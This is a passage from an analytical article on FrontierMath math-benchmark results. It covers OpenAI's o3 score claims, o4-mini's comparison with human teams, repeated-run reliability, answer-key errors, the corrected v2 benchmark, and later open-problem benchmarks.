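When OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became public in January, Fortune (2025) wrote that it raised questions about the company's performance claims. After Epoch AI published its April scores, Crouse reported that o3 had performed worse than OpenAI originally stated. But TechCrunch argued that the gap did not mean OpenAI had lied, because the company's December results included a lower score that matched Epoch AI's.

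That defence is valid but incomplete. Chen also mentioned the aggressive settings in the same sentence as the 25%, and Zhou warned of differences when the released model came out. But Chen compared o3 under those settings with models that Epoch AI had run in an ordinary way. The fairer comparison, between 2% and the lower score of about 7%, would still have shown a large improvement. Viewers could not make that comparison confidently because OpenAI had not explained what the two shades meant.

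Even specialists drew the wrong conclusion from the announcement. The next day, Glazer told Matolcsi he expected o3 to win an easy gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. Matolcsi, a former silver medallist, later tried o3-mini, for which OpenAI had reported an even higher FrontierMath score. To his knowledge, it could not solve any recent Olympiad problem. He attributed this mainly to the difference between finding a numerical answer and writing a proof. He had also used the ordinary chat version, without the long reasoning that Glazer saw in OpenAI's run.

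## What later tests and the corrected benchmark showed

We can't tell much about mathematical ability from a score of 17% without knowing what people would score on the same problems. Epoch AI's competition at MIT provides a partial comparison. o4-mini solved 22% of the 23 problems and the average team solved 19%, a lead of less than one problem. Epoch AI reported that the teams' scores ranged from 13% to 26%. Every problem o4-mini solved was also solved by at least one team.

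The average probably understates what a well-chosen team could do, because the harder problems came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory, and no team had specialists in all four. The 35% of problems that at least one of the eight teams solved overstates it, because that figure gives people eight attempts at each problem and o4-mini one. Epoch AI estimated that a fair human score on these problems was 20–30%. More time might have raised the human score, since participants who answered a survey had spent about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone. But Epoch AI had chosen problems that suited the participants' knowledge, which helped the teams.

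### Why the human score for the whole benchmark is uncertain

Tier 3 problems made up a far larger share of the competition than of the full benchmark. To correct for this, Epoch AI calculated a success rate for each tier and weighted the rates by each tier's share of the benchmark. This weighting makes some problems count much more than others.

| Tier | Problems in the competition | Share of the full benchmark | Weight of one competition problem |
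|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 20% | 5 points |
| 2 | 3 | 40% | 13.3 points |
| 3 | 16 | 40% | 2.5 points |

The weighting raises the average team's score to about 30% and the teams' combined score to 52%. But it also gives o4-mini 37%, nearly double the 19% that Epoch AI measured on the full benchmark at the same effort.

Five correct answers produce that 37% only if one is from Tier 1, two are from Tier 2 and two are from Tier 3. If o4-mini had missed one of those Tier 2 problems, the estimate would have fallen to about 23%. Epoch AI also suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than most in those tiers. If so, the human estimates are too high as well. Reducing them in the same proportion as o4-mini's would give roughly 15% to 27%, but people's scores might not fall as much as the model's did. Epoch AI's own best guess was 30–50%.

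So o4-mini did about as well as strong teams on 23 problems, under a time limit that favored the model. It is unknown whether o4-mini would have matched them on the full benchmark.

### Finding a number and proving a theorem

People and models in the competition both had to find answers that a program could check. In *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, written before o4-mini came out, David Matolcsi argues that this format makes models look like better mathematicians than they are. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers and found it surprisingly hard to make such problems creative. He thought the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty is in calculating correctly. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems were like this too, despite their advanced subject matter.

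He thought the nearly equal scores OpenAI had reported for o3-mini across the tiers supported this. He guessed that each tier contained some problems that needed few ideas, and that the model was solving those. But Epoch AI's own tests of o3-mini did not show this pattern.

He also gave the ordinary chat version of o3-mini problems from a Hungarian school competition. In one, a grasshopper jumps around the positive integers and lands on each exactly once, and the solver must decide whether its jumps can also have every possible length exactly once. o3-mini failed every time he tried it, and consistently got even the yes-or-no answer wrong. Four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader had solved it. A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath replied that the grasshopper problem was easy and used a standard method, which to him showed how hard it is to predict what a model can solve.

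Matolcsi did not test o4-mini, and his argument does not challenge the April ranking. He accepted that a higher FrontierMath score probably reflects greater mathematical ability, but he doubted that anyone outside Epoch AI could tell from a score how useful a model would be to a mathematician.

o4-mini seemed more capable at a meeting in Berkeley in May 2025, where Epoch AI had invited thirty mathematicians to finish the last batch of Tier 4 problems and offered $7,500 for each problem the model could not solve. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, the participants were stunned by how much it could do. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped lead the meeting, gave o4-mini what he called a good PhD-level problem. It looked up the related literature, solved a simplified version first, and had the correct answer in about ten minutes.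 By the end of the weekend, the group had found ten problems it could not solve.

The account doesn't include the number of problems the group tried, so we can't calculate a score from it. Ono also worked as a freelance consultant for Epoch AI. He described his problem as an open question, but participants were supposed to bring problems they could solve themselves, so he probably meant one without a published answer. o4-mini also seems to have searched the literature online, which Epoch AI did not allow in its April test.

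Ono's story partly supports Matolcsi. o4-mini's solution ended with a remark that no citation was necessary because o4-mini had computed the number itself. A correct number was enough to solve the problem, but a mathematician would still want a proof. Yang Hui He, another mathematician quoted in the article, worried that o4-mini's confident presentation, which he called "proof by intimidation", would lead people to trust it too readily.

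### How long the lead lasted

o4-mini kept its lead for about three months, until ChatGPT agent scored 27% in July 2025. OpenAI ran that test itself, 16 times, and Epoch AI graded the answers. ChatGPT agent could search the web, so its score is not strictly comparable with o4-mini's. By October it had solved 14 problems that no other model had, and Epoch AI thought web search was the likely reason, since some problems require adapting obscure results.

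GPT-5, released on 7 August, overtook o4-mini without using web search. It scored 25% at medium effort and 27% at high effort on Epoch AI's usual test.

Repeated runs help show what had improved, because a single score combines how many problems a model can solve at all with how reliably it solves them. Across Epoch AI's 20 runs, o4-mini solved 33% of the problems at least once. It succeeded on those problems a little more than half the time (18/33 ≈ 55%) and never solved the other two thirds. If it had had an 18% chance on every problem, it would have solved about 98% of them at least once in 20 runs (1 − 0.82²⁰).

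Epoch AI also ran GPT-5 at medium effort 32 times, with ten times the usual token budget.

| Number of GPT-5 runs | Solved at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 29% |
| 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 39% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 45% |
| 32 | 46% |

GPT-5 solved 45% of the problems at least once in 16 runs, and a single run solved about 64% of those. It was somewhat more reliable than o4-mini, but the larger change was in the share of problems solved at least once, which rose from 33% to 45%. Part of that gain may have come from GPT-5's larger token budget.

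Each doubling of the number of runs added less than the one before. Epoch AI then picked ten problems that no model had solved and gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each, but it solved none of them. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 would not pass 50% however many times it ran, and that all the existing models together would stay below 70%. The models' failures turned out to be partly due to the problems themselves.

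### A larger budget and a corrected benchmark

Epoch AI changed the test twice after April 2025. In November it introduced the larger token budget because models were increasingly exceeding the old limit. It then reran only some recent, strong models.

The second change was much bigger. When Epoch AI launched FrontierMath, it estimated that about 7% of the problems had errors. In October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2%, but assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. Errors in the public problems had been warning signs. In early 2025, Matolcsi needed only five minutes to see that a sample problem that had been online for four months made no sense as written. In January 2026, Epoch AI corrected another mistake in a public problem and found that several models had correctly answered the question as worded, while the answer key was for the question its author had intended.

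By May 2026 an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid. After people had checked the flags, Epoch AI released v2 on 12 June, addressing errors in 42% of all problems. For Tiers 1–3, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected problems and 5 removed ones, together 43% of the original 300. That leaves 295 problems, 285 of them private.

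If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the highest possible score on v1 was about 57%. GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved about half the problems in March 2026, would then have been close to the maximum, and GPT-5's apparent limit of 50% would have reflected errors in the answer key as much as GPT-5's ability. If errors were as common among the 23 competition problems, about ten of those were faulty, and the human teams' scores understate what they could do. The comparison between the teams and o4-mini is less affected, because both faced the same faulty problems.

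### The rescored models

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that all scores rose on v2 while the ranking of models stayed similar. Epoch AI now lists o4-mini at 36%, and its *o3* entry lists the larger model at 33%. These appear to be v2 scores for Tiers 1–3, since Epoch AI's *GPT-5* entry lists its Tiers 1–3 score separately from its Tier 4 score. None of the three entries gives a reasoning effort, so different settings could account for some of the gap between o4-mini and o3.

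Chance could easily account for all of o4-mini's 3-point lead over o3. With 285 problems, the standard error of the difference is √(0.36 × 0.64/285 + 0.33 × 0.67/285), or about 4 points. The lead is therefore about 0.75 standard errors, and two equally good models would differ by at least that much nearly half the time. The data are consistent with anything from a 5-point advantage for o3 to an 11-point advantage for o4-mini.

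Comparing the models problem by problem would probably not make o4-mini's lead statistically significant. o4-mini solved about nine more problems than o3, which would amount to two standard errors only if the models' results differed on no more than about 20 problems. Even two runs of the same model differ on more than that. A second run of GPT-5 solved about 16 problems that the first had missed, and on average the first would have solved about 16 that the second missed, for a total of about 32 differing results.

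By a rough calculation, the corrections could explain a rise from 17% to 30% in o4-mini's score at high effort. This assumes that models never got credit for a faulty problem in v1. All their correct answers would then have come from the 57% of problems that were sound, so dividing the old score by 0.573 gives the score on those problems.

| Model | Score on v1 | Estimated score on sound problems | Score listed on v2 |
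|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, high effort on v1 | 17% | 30% | 36% |
| o3 | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| GPT-5, medium effort on v1 | 25% | 44% | 55% |
| GPT-5, same effort, ten times the tokens | 29% | 51% | 55% |

The corrections come close to explaining o4-mini's whole rise, since the remaining six points are only about 1.3 standard errors. They explain less than half of o3's rise, and its v2 score is nearly four standard errors above the estimate, so something else must have helped. The larger token budget may have, which would fit the suspicion that the old limit cut o3's reasoning short in April, but a higher effort setting would have produced the same pattern. In either case, o3 seems to have been better at these problems than its 10% suggested. OpenAI's August 2025 table, which showed the two models level, also indicated this.

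To separate the effect of the budget from that of the corrections, we would need a score with the new budget on the old problems. GPT-5 has one, and it suggests that the budget added about 4 points and the corrections far more. No such score for o4-mini or o3 seems to be public. The assumption behind the estimates is also only approximate. If a model sometimes got credit on a faulty problem, its score on the sound ones was lower than the table shows, and if the repaired problems are easier than the rest, v2 scores would rise for that reason alone.

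### Where things stand in late 2026

When v2 came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. OpenAI later reported 98% on Tier 4 for GPT-6 Astra, and Epoch AI now lists a best score of 100%. FrontierMath, which o4-mini led with 17% in April 2025, no longer distinguishes between the strongest models.

o4-mini itself has fallen far behind. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, it ranks 100th of 247 models, tied with four others. o3 is slightly above it. When OpenAI released the two, o3 ranked first on this index and o4-mini second, so FrontierMath was an exception to the general ordering even then.

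Epoch AI has turned to problems that nobody has solved. Its *AI in math* dates the first such collection, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, to January 2026. Each of the collection's 50 problems requires an object, such as a graph or a polynomial, that is hard to find but that a program can check. Most open questions in mathematics require a proof instead, so they don't fit this format. Epoch AI removed two problems in July because their checking programs could not detect correct solutions reliably enough.

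A second collection, *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), drops numerical answers altogether, as Matolcsi had recommended. It contains 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. This makes an answer key unnecessary, but someone still has to translate each conjecture into Lean correctly. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with up to $300 of computation and 72 hours.

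GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. The result probably understates the models' mathematical ability, because a model can find a correct argument and still fail to write it in Lean within the budget. Bloom also chose the problems from those still open in August 2026, after AI had settled several famous ones, including Erdős's unit distance conjecture.
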